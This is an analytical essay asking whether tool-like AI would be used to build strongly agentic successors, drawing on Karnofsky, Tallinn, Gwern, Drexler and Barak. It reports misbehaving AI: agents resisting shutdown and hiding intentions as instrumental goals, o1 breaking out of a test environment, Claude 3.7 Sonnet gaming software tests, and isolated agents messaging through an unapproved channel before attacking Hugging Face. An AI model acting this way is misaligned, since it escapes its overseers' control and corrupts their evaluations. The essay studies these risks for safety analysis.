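# Whether tool-like AI would be used to build strongly agentic successors

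## What tool-like and agentic mean, and the argument in outline

Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe start from the *agency premise*, the claim that the most capable systems will be agents. Agents hold goals over long periods, plan toward them and act on their plans with little supervision. A common reply is that AI could become very capable without being an agent. It could work like a search engine, returning information that people use or ignore. The response to this, called the *deferral argument*, is that people would use such tool-like systems to speed up AI research and that some of this research would go into building agents, so the danger would come later rather than not at all.

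### Why agency matters

Suppose a system has the goal of raising a company's sales over the next ten years. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. It has a similar reason to resist an engineer who wants to change its goal. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence over people, because they would all help it raise sales. The same reasoning applies to almost any other lasting goal.

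*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this reasoning at length. It uses the established term *instrumental goals* for goals that an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Bengio and colleagues count self-preservation, power-seeking and self-improvement among those that help with nearly any goal. They add that a system too weak to prevail openly would have a reason to hide its intentions until it was stronger. Some experiments have already found behaviour of this kind, though in controlled settings that researchers designed to elicit it.

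This reasoning applies only to a system with a lasting goal. If a system answers a question and carries nothing forward, shutting it down interrupts no future project. The case for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the premise that advanced AI will be agentic, which is why skeptics often attack that premise. If advanced AI need not be agentic, one of the main routes to disaster closes, although people could still use a powerful tool to do harm.

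### A scale of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three elements, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions through which a system can change things. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, but an image classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities is not. The classifier would acquire a slight preference if its designers counted errors on one class as twice as serious as errors on another.

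The paper claims that a system needs all three elements to pose the dangers described, and that removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control.

Different kinds of system fall at different points on this scale. A *tool-like* system returns information or proposals for people to use and does not act to bring about outcomes of its own. Its affordances are narrow, and it has no goals for what people do with its output. An *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Most oracles would be tool-like, but some writers have used the word for a system that has goals but whose makers allow it only to answer questions, which is more worrying.

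A *weakly agentic* system can carry out a bounded task in several steps but has no goals that persist beyond it. One example is a coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits some files, runs the tests and stops. A *strongly agentic* system pursues goals across tasks and over long periods, plans how to reach them and works around obstacles. The imaginary sales system is an example.

Systems at different points on this scale differ in their affordances and goal-directedness, but a system anywhere on it can be highly intelligent. A tool-like system might know more chemistry than any living chemist. The deferral argument depends on tool-like systems being intelligent, since a stupid tool would be of little use to researchers.

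The scale also has no sharp boundaries, and the same trained model can fall at different points on it depending on the software around it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user might turn a question-answerer into an agent, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, having other software carry out each answer, and feeding the results back in with the next question.

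### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known early defence of tool-like AI came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making superintelligent agents "friendly", and he suspected that it had assumed without justification that the machines would be agents. He raised the idea by email with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who thought the institute's work valuable, and they later agreed to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

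Karnofsky's model for tool-like AI was Google Maps. A user enters a destination, and Google Maps displays a route so the user can see where it leads, but it does not drive the car. The user can add constraints or change the destination and ask again. Karnofsky imagined a far more capable program of the same type. A user could ask it how to cure a disease or even how to become powerful, and it would return a plan with aids for inspecting the plan's consequences.

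When Tallinn doubted that such a program would stay harmless, Karnofsky wrote out what he thought its code would look like. In simplified notation:

```
utility = build_utility(what the user asked for)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = utility(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far: best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. The loop then takes each possible action, predicts what would follow, scores the prediction, and keeps the action with the best score. The data are fixed in advance, so the program doesn't need to gather more. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to exceed what people and computers could already do, and this function worried Tallinn.

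The last line makes this program a tool, because it reports the best action instead of carrying it out. Replacing `report(best)` with `execute(best)` would make the same program an agent.

Karnofsky (2012) made this contrast the centre of a long public critique of the institute. As he described them, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter given the available data. The agent then performs the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's intermediate effects and the alternatives that also scored well. He held that it is a category error to say that the tool wants anything, and that there is therefore no reason to expect it to deceive its users. He also thought that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run that way. IBM's Watson, for example, acted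 as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could have had it list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

In the emails, Karnofsky called a tool this powerful enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about the program running out of control, and he denied that it would be dangerous in the way the institute feared.

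Karnofsky had also met an objection close to the deferral argument: some people told him that developers would choose to build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness, so the sensible precaution would be security measures that keep people from launching unsafe agents. This reply has some force as a criticism of the institute's research agenda, but it does very little to show that tools make the world safe, because it doesn't dispute the prediction about developers and relies on security measures to stop them.

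Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He had once guessed that relevant experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, and he saw the distinction between tools and agents as a strong candidate for one. He now believed that no established field had the relevant expertise. He did not say that he had given up the distinction.

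### How a language model gets its training

In Karnofsky's picture, programmers write the search for a good action and the final instruction as separate pieces of code, so they can choose which final instruction to include. He thought intelligence probably has this separable structure, though he was not highly confident of it. Developers of today's language models instead train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its abilities come from the training, not from a search and a final instruction that programmers wrote.

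The first stage is *pretraining*. The network receives a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The value of −log *p* is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Repeating this process over huge quantities of text produces a model that can plausibly continue almost any document.

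Bengio and colleagues do not regard a model at this stage as goal-directed, since it matches the patterns in human text and favours no state of the world. They note, however, that the people who wrote the text had goals, and a model that continues their writing will also imitate their pursuit of those goals. A prompt that describes an agent with an aim can therefore elicit agent-like behaviour from a model that has only learned to predict.

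Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. After that, they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and they adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the *reward*, can come from human raters, from a second model that has learned to predict what human raters would like, or from a program that checks, for example, whether software passes its tests. A model or program that does the scoring is a *grader*. The tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule together make up an *environment*.

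When a task takes many steps, the standard aim is to maximise the expected value of a sum such as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The closer γ is to 1, the more there is to gain by giving up reward now for a larger reward later. Training on long tasks of this kind is the obvious way to get a system that plans.

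The training procedure makes some behaviour more likely, but that doesn't settle whether it also gives the model a goal that persists outside training. Bengio and colleagues think it can, because on their account an agent trained this way keeps acting to get the rewards it has learned to anticipate, even in settings where none arrive.

A tool-like system could in principle write text, tasks, scoring rules and training code for people to use, and the deferral argument depends on this possibility.

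### The deferral argument

The thought is nearly as old as the proposal it answers. In June 2011 Tallinn was already telling Karnofsky that he would need to show his tool was very unlikely to be used to create some other kind of advanced AI. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion of the critique, got it into one sentence: "Tools can be used to build agents." Spelled out, the argument runs:

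1. The first transformative AI systems, meaning systems able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, may lack strong agency.
2. They will still speed up AI research.
3. Some developers will want more agentic systems and will use that research to build them.
4. Nothing, the tools included, will stop these developers.
5. So strongly agentic systems arrive anyway.

Premise 1 is a concession to anyone who doubts the agency premise, and it may be generous. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were already focusing on generalist agents. If the first transformative systems turn out to be strong agents, the doubter's objection fails and the deferral argument is unnecessary.

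The speed-up in premise 2 affects when strong agents arrive more than whether they do, because developers who want agents could keep working toward them at the ordinary pace even if the tools were no help. Premise 2 matters because it implies that tool-like AI, the supposed alternative to agents, would make them arrive sooner.

The motives behind premise 3 are easy to find, and the premise requires only that some developers have such motives. Bengio and colleagues list profit, national security and some people's wish to see AI advance as fast as possible, and they argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. Another motive is convenience. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the 2012 post that carried Karnofsky's critique, a system administrator said that he writes a script that answers a question and, once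 it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural, and admitted that the results still surprised him after years of practice. Server scripts are very different from advanced AI, but the wish to save labour requires neither malice nor competition.

Premise 4 is by far the most ambitious. It covers every law, treaty, security measure and technical defence that might be used to prevent strong agents from being built, including defences that the tools themselves help to build, and a single one that worked and lasted would make it false. One point in its favour is that a developer who wants a strong agent has to succeed only once, while the people trying to prevent it have to succeed against every capable developer for as long as the danger lasts. Even Bengio and colleagues, who advocate non-agentic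 AI, accept that others may build agents despite the risks, and they intend their own non-agentic design, Scientist AI, to serve partly as a check on such agents.

If all the premises hold, the agency premise is restored for the long run. Strong agents could still have goals that suit their makers and everyone else, so the case for catastrophe also needs separate arguments that they would be *misaligned*, meaning that they would pursue goals people did not intend. One such argument is that developers may specify a goal that differs from what they meant. Another is that a system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but not in use. Someone could accept the deferral argument in full and still expect researchers to have solved both problems by the time strong agents appear. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on how long researchers have, and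 the conclusion holds whether strong agents arrive one year or forty years after the first transformative tools.

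## The case that tools only postpone agents

Tallinn doubted that a tool AI would stay a tool for long. In emails to Karnofsky in 2011, he argued that its owners could turn it into an agent with very little code, that developers would use it to build the next system, and that competition would push them to stop waiting for human approval. Later writers have added economic and technical reasons to expect this, and the AI industry's history since 2022 provides some evidence for it.

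### The "master" program

The simplest route from tool to agent in Karnofsky and Tallinn's exchange is a short program that Tallinn called a "master". He imagined an oracle that could in principle work out improvements to itself but does not make them. Somebody then connects it to a program with a measurable goal:

```
repeat:
    action = ask_oracle("which action would best serve the goal?")
    carry_out(action)
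```

Tallinn's example was a master that keeps asking an oracle for the best data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Bengio and colleagues later described the same loop, and Tallinn too thought that somebody could create it through a bug as well as deliberately. Two days later Tallinn added that a master could ask for improvements to the oracle's code and install them.

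When Tallinn asked whether this extension would be trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He thought a program that can only send packets might achieve less than a well-funded person with a working body, but that it would probably find ways round that. He was more confident that people would not want to build one. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

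The theory of ideal agents lends some support to Tallinn's argument. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general agent, predicts the consequences of its possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites recent results suggesting that prediction could in principle account for most of what AIXI does. On that view, a developer with a good enough predictor would mainly need to add planning and decision-making around it. The report leaves open how closely the software now built around language models approaches this ideal, so the remaining step may be larger in practice than Tallinn's few lines suggest.

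### Early versions as builders of later ones

Tallinn's second argument drew on how software is made. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and programmers often use one version of a compiler to compile the next. He expected AI developers to use early versions of their systems to help build later ones, because people and machines have different strengths and achieve more together than either does alone. He later added that software teams are always looking for programming talent and would be unlikely to ignore a system they already had that could program well. Such a system would not have to improve itself, since it could write a different one.

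Karnofsky agreed that developers would use tools on the way to more advanced AI, but he doubted that a machine less intelligent than people could rewrite itself, unaided, until it surpassed them. A chess program can learn by trial and error because programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole world. He argued that without such a simulation, developers would have to understand general intelligence well enough to write down what counts as an improvement, and that anyone who understood it that well could build the tool directly.

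He also thought a tool might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own predictions. He expected its designers to copy the human method of prediction, which evolution had refined over millions of years of trial and error that a computer could not repeat. Tallinn replied that human reasoning evolved recently and is probably far from optimal, because evolution started from unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking.

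Developers have since found a way around the obstacle Karnofsky described. They pretrain a model on human text and then apply reinforcement learning in many limited environments, without a formal account of general intelligence or a simulation of the world. Genewein and colleagues report that this later training, much of it on artificial tasks, has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

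The deferral argument depends only on people working with tools, which Karnofsky conceded in 2011. His distinction between this and a machine improving itself alone still matters for how fast progress might go.

### Rivals, and better uses for a tool

On 25 May Tallinn asked Karnofsky to consider several groups, each with its own tool. Each group would want to make its tool's predictions as good as possible and to sabotage the others. It would also want to reduce the time its tool spent idle, including time spent waiting for a person to respond. The easiest way is to let the tool act without waiting.

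Karnofsky accepted that these pressures would exist but thought they would hardly matter, because an owner would have better uses for the tool than improving it. In the owner's place, he would first ask for superweapons and medical advances, and a tool that could write a better general intelligence could probably supply those too. The first reckless owner would then probably win, whether or not the tool had modified itself. Even a week's lead might be enough. An unscrupulous owner would also have good reason to keep reading the tool's plans before acting on them, and would be especially unwilling to release a system that had changed itself beyond recognition.

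This answer is coherent, but it assumes that one owner gets so far ahead that the contest ends almost immediately. If the tools improve gradually and several companies have similar ones, nobody can win in a week, and the pressures Tallinn describes have years to take effect. The answer also offers little reassurance about tools, since it avoids a dangerous agent by supposing that a dangerous person takes over first.

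The two men did not reach agreement. Tallinn put the chance below 10% that the first general AI would be a tool like Karnofsky's, have no harmful side effects *and* never be used to create another kind of general AI. After considering further evidence, he lowered his estimate to probably less than 1%. (He allowed some chance, well under half, that people equipped with narrower AI would block general AI altogether.) Karnofsky thought they differed less over computer science than over philosophy and intuitions about how people would use such a system.

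### Why users would choose agents

The best-known argument about how people would use such systems is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who later expanded it. He argues that people mostly want results, and that advice is a poor substitute. A driver using Google Maps, for example, would rather reach the destination without driving than get good directions. Karnofsky had dismissed this temptation.

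Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and a machine becomes *s* times faster at everything else. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading firm in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Its trading can never become more than twice as fast while the overseer remains, and it will lose to firms that remove theirs. The better the machine gets, the more the overseer costs. The same limit applies to research in which people perform some of the steps.

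People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the computer was doing most of the playing and the person was choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. What people still contributed was largely the preparation of openings.

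In one commercial example, YouTube's engineers replaced a system that predicted a user's next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounted for how a recommendation affected what the user did later. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a good example of a tool. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to increase user traffic and advertising revenue, and the routes it recommends change the congestion it then measures. He calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent". But the company aims to earn revenue and the route-finding program need not, so the example mainly shows that a tool can be part of a larger agent.

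He grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow the adoption of agents or stop it in some fields. His evidence also comes mostly from areas such as trading and games, where success is easy to measure and feedback is quick. The economic argument therefore doesn't show that every user will prefer an agent, but it strongly supports premise 3 of the deferral argument, which needs only some developers to want one.

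### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern also claims, more ambitiously, that agents will be more *intelligent* than tools, even at answering questions. A tool learns from whatever data its makers provide. A system that can choose its own data, decide how long to think about each problem and run its own experiments should learn more from the same effort.

A toy problem shows how large the gain can be. Suppose that every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "low" or "high", and a program has to find the point where the labels change. If it is given the labels of randomly chosen numbers, it needs on the order of 1/ε examples to locate the point to within ε, or roughly a thousand for an error of 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to have labelled, it can pick the middle of the remaining interval each time. Each label then halves the uncertainty, so the program needs about log₂(1/ε) examples,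 or about ten for the same error.

Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can focus on the informative parts of an input or spend more computation on hard cases. Other programs can choose the training examples or search for a better network design. A robot learning to grip can try its best movement so far and improve on it, whereas a set of random arm movements might not include a single successful grip. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it had to play against itself to go from professional to superhuman strength. Programs trained only on human games can also fail badly against strategies so poor that no human in the data tried them.

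These examples are good evidence that choosing what to compute and observe improves learning. They are much weaker evidence that strong agency does, because Gwern counts almost any choice as an action. A network that attends to one part of a photograph has not acquired a goal for the world, and neither has a classifier that requests more pictures of cats. Gripping an object and playing Go do involve pursuing an outcome over many steps, but the task ends when the object is in the hand or the game is over.

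In reply, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes separating the component that acts from the component that predicts. Ordinary software around a predictor could run searches, query databases and pass the results back, under rules that people can audit. If a learned component chose the searches, it would be judged by whether they made the answer to the current question more accurate, never by their effect on the world. This would capture some of the gains Gwern describes without giving the predictor any goals. The paper leaves the design of a complete system with tool use to later work, so it offers little evidence that such a system could compete with an agent trained without these restrictions.

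### A short proof and its conditions

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. Call a rule for choosing outputs a *policy*. A tool can only report, while an agent can report or act, so every policy open to the tool is also open to the agent. If *T* is the set of policies open to the tool, *A* the set open to the agent, and *V* the average score a policy earns, then *T* lies inside *A* and

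max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

Where acting is no help, the best agent simply reports and the two sides are equal. Where acting helps, the agent's side is larger.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, and developers' training may not find them. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for later gains to outweigh the losses from exploring.

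The best agent gains something by acting, but a trained agent may fall further short of its best policy than a trained tool does. The trained agent comes out ahead only if the gain is larger than this extra shortfall. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train and sometimes need more data, all of which could make the extra shortfall large. He expects the balance to move in agents' favour as hardware and datasets grow and as tasks become harder and more valuable, but this is a forecast about technology and not part of the proof.

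The comparison also depends on *V* covering everything the owner cares about. A badly trained agent can delete a company's database, whereas a badly trained tool can give the company terrible advice about it. If the owner counts such accidents, removing the ability to act may be the better choice until training is reliable. Gwern also acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent, since "match or exceed" includes matching.

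Calling an agent a "match" for a tool is misleading about safety. An agent that gives the same answers as the tool, and currently does nothing but report them, can still act when acting would score better, so it doesn't give the same assurance that nothing else will happen.

### Agents that nobody ordered

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers may get agents even if they don't want them. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that wishing for a docile tool is not enough to make an AI one, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. They cite o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values that a software test expected instead of writing a program that worked, although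 neither Anthropic nor its users wanted this.

If they are right, even a company that wants to sell only tools may end up with agents. The examples show that models can pursue a score in ways their makers did not intend, which is one part of agency. But in each example the model is trying to succeed at its current task, and showing that models would have goals that outlast the task would take a further argument.

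Genewein and colleagues make a similar forecast, though they accept that a system could in theory be superintelligent without being an agent. They expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous because human feedback is slow and expensive, which gives developers an ongoing reason to reduce it. They add that a system has to rely more on its own internal objectives as human corrections become rarer. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also hold that tools naturally evolve toward agency, but they take much of their economic case directly from Gwern, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

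### From chat models to agents

For about two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Karnofsky's picture described the leading products fairly well. They were far more general than Google Maps but did very little on their own.

Researchers were already running language models in a loop with software that carried out each step the models proposed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes several early systems that used this loop, including Reflexion, in which a model kept written notes on its failures and used them to improve on later attempts without retraining. By 2026 the method was textbook material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as language models equipped with tools, memory and supporting software, which repeat a cycle of observing and acting until they reach a goal or use up a budget. Apart from the memory and the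 budget, this is very close to Tallinn's master program.

Companies then made agents their main ambition. In December 2024, Google released Project Mariner, a prototype that operates a web browser. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists similar announcements from Microsoft and xAI in the following months. It also notes that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers reported using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems could translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

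The most widely used measure of this change comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and, for the last two models, its later updates.

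| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

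In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The exact values are uncertain. METR's earlier figure for GPT-5, which Grey and Segerie quote, was 2 hours 17 minutes, and it rose by more than half when METR revised its tests. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But errors of this size are small compared with an increase from minutes to many hours.

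This history is good evidence for premise 3. The companies with the best tool-like systems spent heavily on making them act, and said openly that customers and investors wanted this. Karnofsky had predicted that people would connect such software to an acting agent only once they were very confident it was safe, and by 2026 that prediction was plainly wrong.

The same history does not show strong agency, because a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it holds a goal. The model may finish sixteen hours of human work in much less time, and if it then stops, it is still weakly agentic in the sense used here. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that METR's tasks are relatively clean, that many employers would find a 50% success rate useless, and that the time a task takes a human does not indicate how long an agent can safely run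 unattended.

The behaviour that came closest to strong agency appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents worked together to get around obstacles on a scale that no chat model of 2023 could have managed. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This connects the attack to their assigned task and leaves open whether any of their goals would have lasted beyond it.

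## The case that research and its products can both stay tool-like

Tallinn and Gwern expected tools to give way to agents because agents would get more done. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that agents would get more done. His report, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future in which AI passes human ability through a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job. He calls this collection *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS.

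A service is anything a system does for a user, such as translating a letter or designing an engine. One service is developing new services, so when no existing system can do a job, people can have the collection build one that can. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He avoided the term AGI because it makes people picture an agent.

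Many of these services would be tool-like, but others would be weakly agentic, since Drexler includes task-focused agents such as self-driving cars. He claims that neither the research nor its useful products require a *strong* agent.

### Improvement without a self-improver

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined this as one agent rewriting its own code. Drexler describes a similar feedback loop without such an agent. He reasons that if advances in AI let people automate any human task, people can also automate the parts of AI research that humans still do. The automated research then produces further advances.

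Developing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and designing a chip are separate jobs that different systems can do, and a system that does one needs little information about the others. A better training algorithm can improve many systems, including the ones that search for the next algorithm. By 2017 researchers were already using automated searches to find network designs and training rules. People still had to decide what the searches would cover, and Drexler expected them to keep doing so for some time.

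On this account, recursive improvement and agency are separable. The research community as a whole gets better at producing AI, but no member has to improve itself or hold a lasting goal. Drexler calls agents "useful products, not necessary components". In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler advocated manufacturing with atomic precision rather than machines that copy themselves.

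### One research cycle

Suppose a water company wants a system that designs pumping stations. Under Drexler's scheme the work might go like this:

1. A research system proposes a new training algorithm. Its score depends on how well networks learn with the algorithm and how much computing power they use.
2. Testing systems train networks with this algorithm and its rivals, run the networks on benchmarks and compare the results. Their scores depend on accurate measurement.
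3. A development system chooses components, training data and a measure of performance, and uses them to train a design system. Its score depends on how well the design system handles sample problems.
4. The design system discusses the company's needs, turns them into a specification, and generates and simulates candidate stations. It returns several good ones with their costs and risks.
5. The company's engineers choose a station and build it. Data on its performance help developers produce the next version of the design system.

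Each AI system's goals end when its job is done. The design system may have to predict how a pump will wear over thirty years, but only the company has the goal of keeping the water running that long.

Drexler uses this difference to answer the argument about instrumental goals. He argues that a system translating one sentence would waste computing power if it tried to gather resources or stay switched on, so training that rewards efficiency will tend to remove such efforts.

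A system with a limited goal can still use extreme means to reach it. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a program meant to play the best possible chess could convert every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that practical tasks also have limits on time and cost. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by agents whose only task was to complete a test, is evidence that these limits may not be enough. Training removes off-task behaviour only if the score penalises it. A short task is therefore a good reason to expect that a system won't make plans for the next decade, but a weaker reason to expect that it will stay within its job today.

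### Advice without manipulation

Step 4 also raises the worry that a system that gives advice might learn to manipulate the people who follow its advice, since it affects the world through them. Drexler thinks whether it would depends on what developers reward.

Let *V* be the value of the outcome if the client follows the advice, *V*₀ the value if the client ignores it, and *p* the probability that the client follows it. If developers score the system on results, its expected score is

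*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀.

When *V* is greater than *V*₀, the system can raise this score by exaggerating the benefits of its plan, which raises *p*. Drexler proposes scoring the advice on the outcome *given that the client follows it*, which is *V*. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client follows it and nothing otherwise. An honest description persuades 60% of clients, and a misleading one persuades 90%. Scored on results, the honest description gets an average of 6 and the misleading one gets 9. Under Drexler's rule both get 10, so the system gains nothing by misleading anyone.

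The rule is sound, but developers have to estimate *V* for advice nobody followed, and a system could learn to exploit errors in their estimates. Developers also have to want to use the rule, and Drexler expects competition to favour systems that tell customers what they like to hear, as it already favours news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

### Why a general agent might add little

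One argument for agents is that a machine that has to wait for people can only work so fast. Drexler replies that people don't have to take part in every step of basic research to stay in charge of it. They can set its objectives and monitor it from outside while the experiments run at full speed. New algorithms have no direct effect on the world until somebody builds them into an application, and human guidance is part of building an application people want.

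Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over some decisions to AI, such as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. Strategy is different because the stakes are higher and there is usually time to think. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and he expects that senior leaders would rather choose among those options than give up their authority.

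He also argues that to learn any new job, a general agent would need some internal equivalent of all the research, testing and development in the cycle above. Putting all of this inside one agent doesn't make it simpler, and it makes the parts harder to inspect and replace. Developers with technology good enough to build such an agent could also first use that technology to speed up ordinary research and provide the same services directly.

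This argument works best for buyers who want a particular service. It works less well for someone who wants to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no further effort, because an agent would spare that person from deciding which services to order.

### The intelligence forklift

Drexler wrote before large language models became the centre of AI development. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related case about how developers train these models. He compares himself with Olga Liashchuk, a strength athlete who can carry a 300 kg load. Barak is much weaker, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is. He suggests treating intelligence, like strength, as a property of a whole system and not only of an individual. In his analogy, a pretrained language model is the forklift, and either a person or an AI agent can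 use its ability.

A forklift of this kind could be extremely capable without being an agent, because people can express many problems as text for a model to continue. Barak's example is a future model that is given all of the past year's physics papers and asked to predict the next one, which it could do well only by doing physics.

Barak also argues that most of an agent's intelligence has to come from the forklift, the model trained to predict static data. That training is fast because the correct next token is already in the data. A system that learns by acting has to wait for the results, and Barak thinks developers could never fit trillions of training steps into that process. He described a stock-trading agent in which GPT-4, the predictor, took 99.9% of the computing power, with a thin layer of further training and prompting on top.

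That figure is out of date, given the growth in reinforcement learning that Genewein and colleagues report. Much of this training takes place in artificial environments that return a score quickly, which weakens Barak's point about waiting. Pretraining may still supply most of what a model knows, since the share of computing power used by a stage of training doesn't measure how much ability it adds. But it is no longer safe to assume that the agent is a thin layer.

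Even if Barak's figure still held, it would somewhat support the deferral argument. If the forklift takes 99.9% of the computing power, anyone who already has one can add the agent with about a thousandth of the total.

Barak compares AI to a forklift. If many people and agents can use the same one, no single agent is likely to be far more intelligent than everyone else, so he expects many agents with competing aims rather than one dominant agent. He adds that this might not be any safer.

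### Would one integrated system do better?

Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he doubts that services would stay competitive after that. Powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can match a unified agent.

He argues that some tasks are hard to divide among separate services. To write his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. A system might still have parts, but it would probably work better if training shaped them and their connections than if people had to specify or understand them. Different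 jobs also use many of the same faculties, so it is efficient to put those faculties in one system that can learn new jobs quickly.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher who studied Drexler's report, also thought that unified agents would work better. Drexler thinks this intuition is an illusion, and that a unified agent seems simpler because its inner workings are hidden. He expects broad abilities to come from combining focused ones, as a self-driving car combines vision with planning.

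Developments since 2019 support Ngo and Shah on this point. The leading developers train one large model and use it for translation, programming, research and much else, instead of building a separate system for each job. But a single model with many abilities can do each job separately and then stop. Drexler's example was a translator that might need to know history and chemistry to translate well, but would still only translate. The success of general models therefore counts against his forecast of specialised components more than against his claim that improvement doesn't require lasting goals.

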